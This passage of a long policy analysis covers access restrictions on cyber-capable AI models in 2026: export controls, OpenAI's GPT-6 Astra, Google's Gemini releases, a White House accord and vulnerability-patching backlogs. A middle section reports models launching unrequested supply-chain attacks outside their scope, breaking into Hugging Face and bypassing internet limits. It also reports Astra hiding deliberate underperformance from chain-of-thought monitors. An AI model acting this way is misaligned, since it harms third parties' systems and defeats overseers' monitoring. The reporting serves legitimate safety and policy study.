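- The intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick used it to cover every foreigner in the world, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

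The law firm accepts that public information about the models gave grounds for the fear of foreign intelligence services. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government's retreat on 30 June may have left the court little to decide. Rep. Liccardo's office had also questioned the new use of these powers on 18 June, in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic has proposed a statute that would settle the question of authority if Congress passed it. The request to OpenAI needed no legal authority, and it left OpenAI and its customers with no order to challenge.

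The government's expertise is a reason to give it some role. The NSA and CAISI can test models against classified knowledge of real attacks, and intelligence agencies may know that a respectable-looking applicant is a front for a foreign state. That knowledge is a reason to let the agencies object to particular customers, which Altman overlooks when he separates testing models from choosing customers. It does not justify having officials approve every customer, because developers know more than they do about which small firms maintain important programs.

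But the people who decided in June may not have been the ones who knew most. Kessler confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the order to Anthropic. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but not letters like the one Lutnick sent. If Reuters' source is right that the government had approved Fable 5, one set of officials overruled another within a week of the launch. Lutnick wanted all parts of the government to approve GPT-5.6, apparently to avoid repeating this.

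The administration's best argument is that it can act quickly. Agents can attack many targets in hours, so a government that had to write a rule and invite comments would act months too late. In the Fable 5 case, the shutdown took effect within hours of the letter, but undoing it took 18 days. Approved American organisations waited two weeks for permission to use Mythos 5 again, and foreign defenders waited longer.

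Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) objects that a restriction just before release comes too late to slow the development of such models. This is true, but it is a weak objection to a measure meant to stop strangers from misusing them. A stronger objection in the paper is that cutting off foreigners also cuts off allied safety institutes and defenders, whose tests and warnings the United States would need in a shared crisis. Chatham House reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the export controls took it away days later.

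Louise Marie Hurel, who wrote the commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, accepts tiered access. She wants published criteria, shared across companies and countries, and a remedy for people who are denied access. She admits that standards bodies move slowly, so she suggests that governments agree on minimum disclosure now and leave formal standards for later. Her proposal would improve accountability, but it would not help an official who has to make an immediate decision about a dangerous model.

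A law could provide for both by letting officials suspend a model immediately, requiring them to show the developer their evidence within a few days, and ending the suspension automatically unless an independent reviewer upheld it. Anthropic's principles are compatible with this, though the company has not explained how its statutory process would handle emergencies.

The June decisions did worst on accountability. Lutnick made rules for one company in a private letter and could change the list of approved customers whenever he liked. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. A Republican member, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

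Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out favouritism. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. When Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its say over partners against companies "that have any sort of conflict with the administration." There is no public proof that this happened to Anthropic. The government also made a request to OpenAI, with which it had no such conflict, which suggests that officials were also worried about the capability itself. But it threatened only Anthropic with prosecution, and without published criteria outsiders cannot tell whether the difference was justified.

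### The framework that stayed secret

The voluntary framework was supposed to replace this improvisation. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the agencies had finished it by the 1 August deadline and announced a meeting with companies for the next day, but gave no details of the framework's contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

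CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted it released. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that had read it were large, while developers of open-source models had largely been left out of the preview. Large companies can plan launches around the rules they have seen, while smaller rivals have to guess whether their next model will qualify as covered and how long a review will take.

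The White House could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long each step may take, how a developer can contest a result and how the government chooses partners. Publishing this would not give attackers anything useful. The order offers little help here, because it expressly creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court against the government.

The White House does not appear to have published the framework later in the autumn. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for strengthening Trump's order so that people would not have to rely on trust in institutions to accept the results of AI systems. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September covers their internal controls and auditors, and does not describe how the government reviews a model.

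The government's ability to carry out such reviews had also become doubtful. By November it had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, and no permanent director. It had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

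Some people thought closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics feared that the administration would alter or mute findings that the industry disliked. That fear is reasonable even if nobody has interfered yet, because outsiders can't detect interference at a centre that publishes nothing. The possibility of interference also matters for the Fable 5 case, because Anthropic and Kessler cited the centre's work to support opposite conclusions.

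### Powers over access in the EU and China

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has had the power under the AI Act to restrict a general-purpose model's access to its market. RUSI's commentary contrasts the Act with Trump's order. The Act's published articles allow the EU's AI Office to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and appoint independent experts to help. Developers therefore know more about what the regulator may ask for, though not everything, because the EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it. Hurel notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

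The EU can keep a model out of Europe, but it cannot make an American company supply one that Washington has restricted. The June shutdown showed European governments that they could lose a model overnight, and Hurel expects such episodes to strengthen calls for European and British models. She also expects poorer countries to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI programme builds on them.

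China was reportedly considering export limits of its own. These could keep future Chinese models inside the country, but they could not recover weights that people abroad have already downloaded. They would also weaken a common argument against American restrictions, that customers denied American models will switch to Chinese ones.

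## August to December 2026: GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and two kinds of risk

Developers made the next major decisions on access. Between August and October 2026, OpenAI and Google each delayed or limited the release of models that were unusually good at hacking. They feared both that criminals would misuse the models and that the models would act against other people's systems without being asked to.

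### From a possible danger to a Critical rating

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, based on tests from the previous few days. It paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights.

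On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. A model reaches the level if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find zero-day vulnerabilities and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

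OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's experts tested Astra on two hardened systems (ones given extra layers of protection), a widely used browser and an operating system. They gave Astra the source code and the goal of taking over each system, and let it start up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas.

After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra took over the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model in June, had not produced a working browser exploit in the company's tests.

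Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated because Astra may have seen the flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In that test, Astra took full control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-day vulnerabilities it discovered while doing so.

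These figures come from OpenAI, which withheld the names of the browser and the operating system because some users may not have installed fixes. One outside check came from Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several zero-day vulnerabilities but did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

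Irregular's result casts some doubt on the Critical rating, since both conditions for that rating concern hardened targets. Irregular's and OpenAI's tests used different systems, and OpenAI may have given the model more time and helpers. But OpenAI's own successes against hardened systems cover only one browser and one operating system, while its definition requires "many" critical systems. Given this doubt, OpenAI seems to have chosen the higher rating. That was sensible, because the rating determined how much protection the company had to build.

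### Why OpenAI released a model it rated Critical

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical. OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on a confidential report about the safeguards, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published a summary without the details that might help attackers.

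The safeguards against misuse had to prevent three kinds of catastrophe in particular: a self-spreading exploit in a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial equipment, and an intrusion into the financial system causing billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers, and planned to review suspicious activity afterwards. If an account looks risky, Astra also refuses most dual-use requests that it would accept from others.

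OpenAI tested the trained refusals with prompts written to get past them. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker with ten prompts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real risk could be higher, because attackers learn from failed attempts. It could also be lower, because most people write weaker prompts than OpenAI's testers, and the test left out the classifiers and account bans that protect the public version.

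OpenAI's decision differs from Anthropic's in April, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model had a similar skill at building exploits. Anthropic did not yet have cyber safeguards that it trusted for a public release. Its policy also had no threshold for hacking, so it did not specify what protection would be enough. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards when a model has a dangerous ability, and the company judged that its latest safeguards were adequate.

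The public could already use Fable 5, which Anthropic had built on a Mythos-class model with the hacking functions blocked. Anthropic had taken much the same approach as OpenAI three months before Astra's release. The companies differed more over whether the safeguards were ready when they had to decide than over whether such a model could ever be sold.

Withholding a model from the public limits the damage if its safeguards fail, because few people can exploit the failure. A public release lets many more people look for a jailbreak, so it requires much more confidence in the safeguards. OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but outsiders cannot read the full report behind the decision.

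### Who received Astra's advanced functions

The public version of Astra can review code and write fixes, but it refuses requests such as creating a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). OpenAI offered more advanced functions to a small group of testers, but its announcement did not name them or explain how they were chosen. Anthropic had at least named its launch partners for Mythos Preview.

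OpenAI planned to extend these functions through Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its programme for defenders. According to the system card, the public version completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits in OpenAI's tests, and the Blue version completed 92%. On simulated attacks like those penetration testers carry out, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. On a separate set of more advanced requests, the Blue version fully completed only 3.5%.

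By November, however, OpenAI required approval for Red, the upper tier, before unlocking Astra's advanced functions. These functions had therefore become available to some organisations but not to independent researchers.

OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Public users can still ask Astra to find and repair a flaw, but they may struggle to convince a sceptical software supplier that the flaw is dangerous. An attacker who gets past the safeguards can use the capabilities that OpenAI withholds from these defenders.

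### Google's 13 days

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but briefly kept it from the public entirely, offering it first to members of its Fairwind Program for cyber defenders. According to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, the company wanted to use early testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards before expanding access. It gave no date for a public release.

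ENTER.CO's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Fairwind had more than 650 member organisations before Argon arrived, compared with about 200 in Anthropic's partner programme, Project Glasswing, after its expansion in June. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the defenders the programme prioritises. Members must use phishing-resistant sign-in methods and may give access only to in-house teams that work on cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, calls members' access "guardrail-free".

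Google opened access to Argon on 13 October. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that developers and businesses could use it through the API, and paying subscribers through Google's own products. Google also announced that it would add hundreds of partners to Fairwind.

Google followed the same steps with a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) dates selected defenders' access to 28 October and the public release to 10 November. Defenders again had access 13 days before the public.

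The two equal intervals look more like a schedule than separate judgements about when each model's safeguards were ready, though they could be a coincidence. Google also had a commercial reason to move quickly. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes Reuters, which described the release of Argon as an attempt to regain ground against OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays.

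Google's own example shows how little defenders can do in 13 days. During early testing, Argon found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, which could have exposed sensitive personal information. The software's maker might write a fix in that time, but many hospitals would take longer to install it. The short head start matters less if the public version reliably refuses to help attackers, as Google intends. But defenders who use the model without guardrails can tell Google little about how well those guardrails work. Google needed other tests for that, and ENTER.CO reports that internal and outside teams carried them out.

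Google's figures also show how hard it is to compare different companies' restrictions. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* gives Carbon's score on ExploitGym, a test of building exploits, as 54.8%, compared with 42.4% for Astra. The test conditions may have differed, but if the scores are roughly right, Google was selling subscribers a model at least as good at building exploits as the one OpenAI had rated Critical. The companies define their ratings differently, so a customer cannot use them to tell which model is more dangerous.

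Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release. The rules of that process were still not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials influenced which defenders received Argon or how long everyone else had to wait.

### When a model exceeds its instructions

Checking users' identities and limiting access to selected partners do not stop an honest user's agent from attacking something outside its assignment. In September, OpenAI said that Astra could cause severe harm through either misuse or such attacks, and required safeguards against both. In July, some of OpenAI's other models had broken into Hugging Face during a test for which the company had switched off its usual safeguards. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

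For Astra, OpenAI added a system that monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop work that appears unauthorised. It covers everyone who uses Astra as an agent, including vetted customers. It can also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra was much less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to go beyond its instructions. The company gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation and planted tempting targets outside the assignment. Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a model that never fails its tests is not necessarily reliable in other settings.

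UK AISI's results were more worrying. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 28 September 2026) reported that the institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with something the target gets from a supplier, such as a software component. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed one that nobody had requested, on targets outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

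Part of this gap may reflect differences in skill, because AISI's figures count completed attacks, and a weaker model that tried and failed would look safer than it was. But greater skill is also a risk, since it makes any unauthorised attack more likely to succeed. The results show that OpenAI's finding of no unauthorised attempts did not hold in every setting. The public version has classifiers and monitoring, so AISI's figures do not measure how often it would behave this way.

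The two kinds of protection can also conflict. Trusted access removes some blocks for people who are unlikely to misuse a model. But if those blocks also stop the model from starting attacks nobody requested, removing them makes such attacks more likely when trusted users run the model. OpenAI therefore relies on monitoring to catch what the blocks would have prevented.

Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, and Astra was much better at controlling what this text revealed. In one experiment, OpenAI told each model to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

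This also matters for decisions about misuse, because a developer cannot set the right safeguards if a model hides its abilities during testing. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra doing this covertly. But Astra hid its abilities in the experiment because OpenAI had told it to, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model could hide the complicated reasoning needed for difficult tasks. UK AISI also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but UK AISI had limited time and did not test whether the model actually evaded it.

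### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-6.1 differed from the one Anthropic gave in April for withholding its own model, because admitting only trustworthy customers would not have solved OpenAI's problem. The decision was consistent with OpenAI's statement on 1 September that models with Astra's hacking skills need a very high standard of alignment, meaning they reliably do what their users and developers intend. But OpenAI gave no figure for that standard, so outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short.

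The decision also shows why a developer cannot assume that a new version will be as safe as the last. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model yet.

Because this danger also exists inside the company, OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent had got around a restriction on internet access during training. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

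The Astra line continued after the report about GPT-6.1. Less than two months later, Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026) listed GPT-6.2 Astra second in a November ranking of models. Some of the strongest models remained restricted, including Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's specialist model GPT-6 Cyber, but mainly because of the risk of misuse.

### The White House accord

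On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on how developers should control their own models. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

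The commitments had few firm dates until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. CNA (2026) reports the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls that monitor alignment |
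| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The accord mainly addresses unauthorised action by models. The White House said the controls were meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". None of the milestones covers which customers should receive a dangerous model, what evidence a developer needs before release, or how a rejected applicant can appeal.

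The companies therefore still make the decisions on access. An auditor can report that a control does not work, but the announced milestones give the auditor no power to stop a release. Each company also hires its own auditor, which may give the auditor a reason not to upset its client. A board can already overrule executives, so a committee adds no new authority, though it may make directors use the authority they have.

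Even so, the accord could improve these decisions. When SaferAI graded twelve developers in 2025, seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. A board that receives a written warning will find it harder to approve a release and later claim ignorance. The effect would be much stronger if the companies also published the auditors' main findings, because customers and legislators could then see when executives had ignored a warning.

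The accord also does not protect against developers that did not sign it. A company that skips the audits could release its models sooner, and the government has announced no penalty for skipping them. The executive order's separate process for examining models before release is also voluntary.

### Discoveries that can spread without the model

By December, developers also had to decide what to do with dangerous knowledge their models had helped produce. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December three US government offices announced that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems in use. The officials said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged those responsible for the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

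ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had shared research with the government. The official statement warned the public about the discoveries in general terms, without giving attackers instructions.

Once someone has published a discovery, restricting the model that made it does little to contain it. An attacker who learns how to break an encryption system may not need the model that found the weakness. The developer therefore has to decide whom to tell, in how much detail and when, much as researchers do when they find a software flaw. But replacing an encryption system can take years, so a few weeks' notice would protect very few people.

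Telling the government early gives it time to protect its own networks and warn others. It also informs the NSA, which has a reason to want some weaknesses to remain because it gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems. An independent body could help decide when to release the details, but it would need cryptographers that both the companies and the public trust.

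## What the restrictions of 2026 achieved and what they cost

Restricting a model gives defenders time to repair software, so the value of the 2026 restrictions depends on how much time defenders got and what they did with it.

### How much time withholding bought

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and kept models of its class off the open market for 63 days, until it put Fable 5 on sale. Fable 5's safeguards may have kept these models' hacking skills from attackers for longer. While those safeguards hold, defenders keep their head start until attackers find a comparable model elsewhere.

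There are several estimates of how long that takes, and they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days | Anthropic's wait before selling a model of this class with safeguards | 9 June 2026 |
| About 4 months (Epoch AI) | How far open-weight models trail the best closed models | Early August 2026 |
| 4 to 7 months (UK AISI) | The lag on cyber tasks | August to early November 2026 |
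| 6 to 12 months (Anthropic) | When many rivals would have models of this class | December 2026 to June 2027 |

Anthropic's forecast runs from 2 June, when the company made it, not from April. It concerns "many other AI companies", and the first rival models arrived sooner. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on some tests in May, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. The two models ended Anthropic's lead over its competitors, but because both had safeguards, they did not necessarily end defenders' lead over attackers.

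An open-weight model would end that lead, because anyone can remove its safeguards. UK AISI's estimate is the most useful because it concerns cyber tasks. But it describes a typical lag, and competitors may have needed longer to match Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI put about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. A model can also match another's test scores without being equally good at building exploits, the skill that worried Anthropic most.

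The head start also varied between defenders. Some partners had used Mythos Preview for weeks before April. Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations on 2 June, at most a week before Fable 5 went on sale, and they first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

### What defenders found and repaired

By 22 May, Anthropic and its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic reports that most partners had each found hundreds, and that several were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many fixes as usual.

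Nobody outside the programme can tell how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have repaired. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software quietly, without the repairs appearing in Anthropic's public records.

The published success rates come from a separate effort, in which Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By 22 May, security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. The model was therefore much more reliable at finding real flaws than at judging how serious they were.

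Few of these flaws had been fixed by then. Software maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of the estimated 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust data it would not release.

Anthropic had already addressed some of this. It expected more fixes soon, since developers conventionally get 90 days before the finder of a flaw publishes the details. It also thought it was missing some repairs that maintainers had made without announcing them. Later totals, which cover flaws of every severity, allow a check. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes those for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

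| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled, as Anthropic had predicted, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic publishes details once the disclosure period ends, so flaws that maintainers haven't fixed by then could become easier to attack.

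VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published in November, is harsher. It compares 37,966 findings with the 217 that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, and calls the result a "staggering failure". Both numbers are real, but the comparison is misleading because most of the 37,966 are suspicions that nobody has checked yet. Cornelißen explains that the 217 also leave out flaws for which maintainers published a fix but the ledger's status didn't change. Including them brings the total to 629.

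The same problem affects VulnCheck's claim that maintainers patched only 15 more flaws between September and November. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives a total of 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard in September, which means about 200 more were patched by November. Both VulnCheck and Cornelißen have an interest in the dispute, because VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Cornelißen runs a small AI search for them.

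### Why repair was the bottleneck

Someone has to reproduce each flaw the model reports, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer then has to design a fix that does not break anything else, and users have to install it. Mythos Preview made flaws much easier to find, so this work piled up. In May, Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity that it had not yet managed to report.

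Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. They were also receiving reports from people using other AI tools. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called his project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same tools kept reporting the same flaws.

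Companies that fix their own code avoid much of this delay. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These may have been easier or less serious than the ones Mythos Preview found. Even so, defenders with a weaker model and control of their own code could fix many flaws while findings from Mythos Preview waited in the queues of open-source projects.

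Checking reports before sending them also helps. Cornelißen's service had reported only 120 flaws in 15 projects, but maintainers had fixed 80% of them. He credits this to checking every finding, which also limits how many flaws the service can handle. Anthropic, which works on a larger scale, also describes human review as the step that limits its pace.

In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to receive reports of flaws and coordinate their repair. Infosecurity Magazine counts at least five projects with similar aims that companies and foundations announced within about two months. Most of these projects started after Anthropic had given its partners the model. A developer planning another restricted release could arrange and pay for the repair work before giving partners access.

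### When the head start runs out

A simple calculation shows how much a head start is worth for a particular flaw:

**Protected period = head start − time to repair**

The head start runs from the day defenders find the flaw until attackers get a comparable model. Time to repair includes checking the flaw, writing the fix and installing it. If the head start is longer than the time to repair, the difference is how long the system is safe from that flaw before attackers can use such a model. If it is shorter, attackers have the model while the system is still vulnerable.

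Anthropic reports that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw. By industry convention, users then have about 45 days to install the fix before the details become public, for a total of 59 days. **The other delays in this table are invented for illustration**, and a month counts as 30 days.

| Case | Time to repair | 63-day head start | 4-month head start | 7-month head start |
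|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt report, fix and installation | 59 days | 4 days | 61 days | 151 days |
| The same, after 60 days waiting for a check | 119 days | −56 days | 1 day | 91 days |
| Prompt fix, but a hospital installs it a year later | 379 days | −316 days | −259 days | −169 days |

The 63-day column shows what would have happened if attackers had broken Fable 5's cyber safeguards on the day it went on sale. Even in the best case, defenders who found a flaw more than four days into the head start would not have finished in time. Seven months would be enough for most flaws that somebody handles promptly, but no delay in the table is long enough to protect the hospital. If the hospital could install fixes within 30 days, it would need 44 days in total and be protected in every column.

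The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because even attackers without a comparable model can use a published fix to attack systems that have not installed it. It is too pessimistic in another, because a negative number indicates only exposure to attack. Other defences may stop an intruder, and many flaws are never worth exploiting.

### Who was left out

Glasswing had about 200 members after June, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of defenders would need such tools. The programme therefore admitted at most about one in a thousand of them. It protected far more people than it admitted, because its members make software that others use. But companies outside the programme got no help with the code they wrote themselves.

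Smaller firms also had less access to the repair work. IBM and Red Hat run Lightwell, a programme that fixes open-source software for business customers and adapts the fixes to old versions. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Lightwell had repaired more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used libraries by October. The companies did not name the libraries, so firms outside the programme have to wait for a public fix and cannot tell until then whether they are running a vulnerable one. Naming the libraries early could help attackers, but the secrecy leaves non-customers exposed for longer.

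**Other countries** had less access too. Glasswing's expansion left out most of the world, and the June export controls then cut off foreign users altogether. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Hendrix (2026) describes alarm in foreign capitals about relying on American AI. In October, after the controls had ended, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was still unclear whether the unpublished US framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

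**Independent researchers** could join only the lowest tiers of the verification programmes. The number of people affected is unclear because the companies did not report refusals in their main announcements.

**Open-source maintainers** could apply for Mythos Preview, but many first encountered it as a source of extra work. In October, Anthropic opened an opt-in scanning service that gives projects the model's findings without access to the model. This is a sensible way to widen the benefits of a restricted model, because an attacker would have to take over a project to abuse the service. But it can also leave maintainers to check the findings themselves. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic sent projects nearly 5,000 unchecked reports at their request.

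According to VulnCheck, curl's developers had published 34 reports, of which they rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen could not confirm the 19 rejections, a figure based on a social media post by curl's lead developer. curl has been examined unusually closely, so results for other projects may be better.

Those left out may have lost less than Anthropic implied in its announcements. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the open letter against the export controls, told Hendrix that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws but not an "unbeatable cyber God". He thinks its greatest strength is writing working exploits, which matters less to a defender who mainly needs to find and fix mistakes.

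### What developers use and the public cannot examine

Restricting a model also widens the gap between what a developer's staff can use and what anyone else can study. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. The public could buy a model of the same class 105 days later, but without the hacking functions. Outsiders lost the chance to examine GPT-6.1 Astra when OpenAI shelved it.

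Writing for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, Amos Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. This is a serious objection to treating restriction as a complete answer to misuse, because employees can misuse a model that customers never see, and thieves can steal it. A company can also gain a great deal from the model before anyone outside knows what it can do.

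Developers partly concede the point. By November OpenAI was reviewing models before its staff used them, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Developers can reply that they know their employees, record what they do and can stop them, which is harder with millions of customers. Publishing every detail of an unreleased model could also help attackers and competitors.

This reply would be stronger if someone other than the developers checked the controls. Anthropic's 24-hour review did not cover misuse, and outsiders learned of the review only when Anthropic chose to publish it. The developers' accounts are also harder to check now that the US government's testing centre, CAISSI, has stopped publishing research. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports on AI systems had stopped.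 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. More money would help it test models, but the public would learn little from those tests unless the centre started publishing again.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht fears that a series of emergency decisions will leave the strongest models with intelligence agencies or political appointees. He considers the security risks real, but he wants protective measures that distribute some of the power instead of only concentrating it. Giving access to a small set of approved partners distributes little power when the company or government that approved them can end their access at any time.

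### Other ways to allocate access

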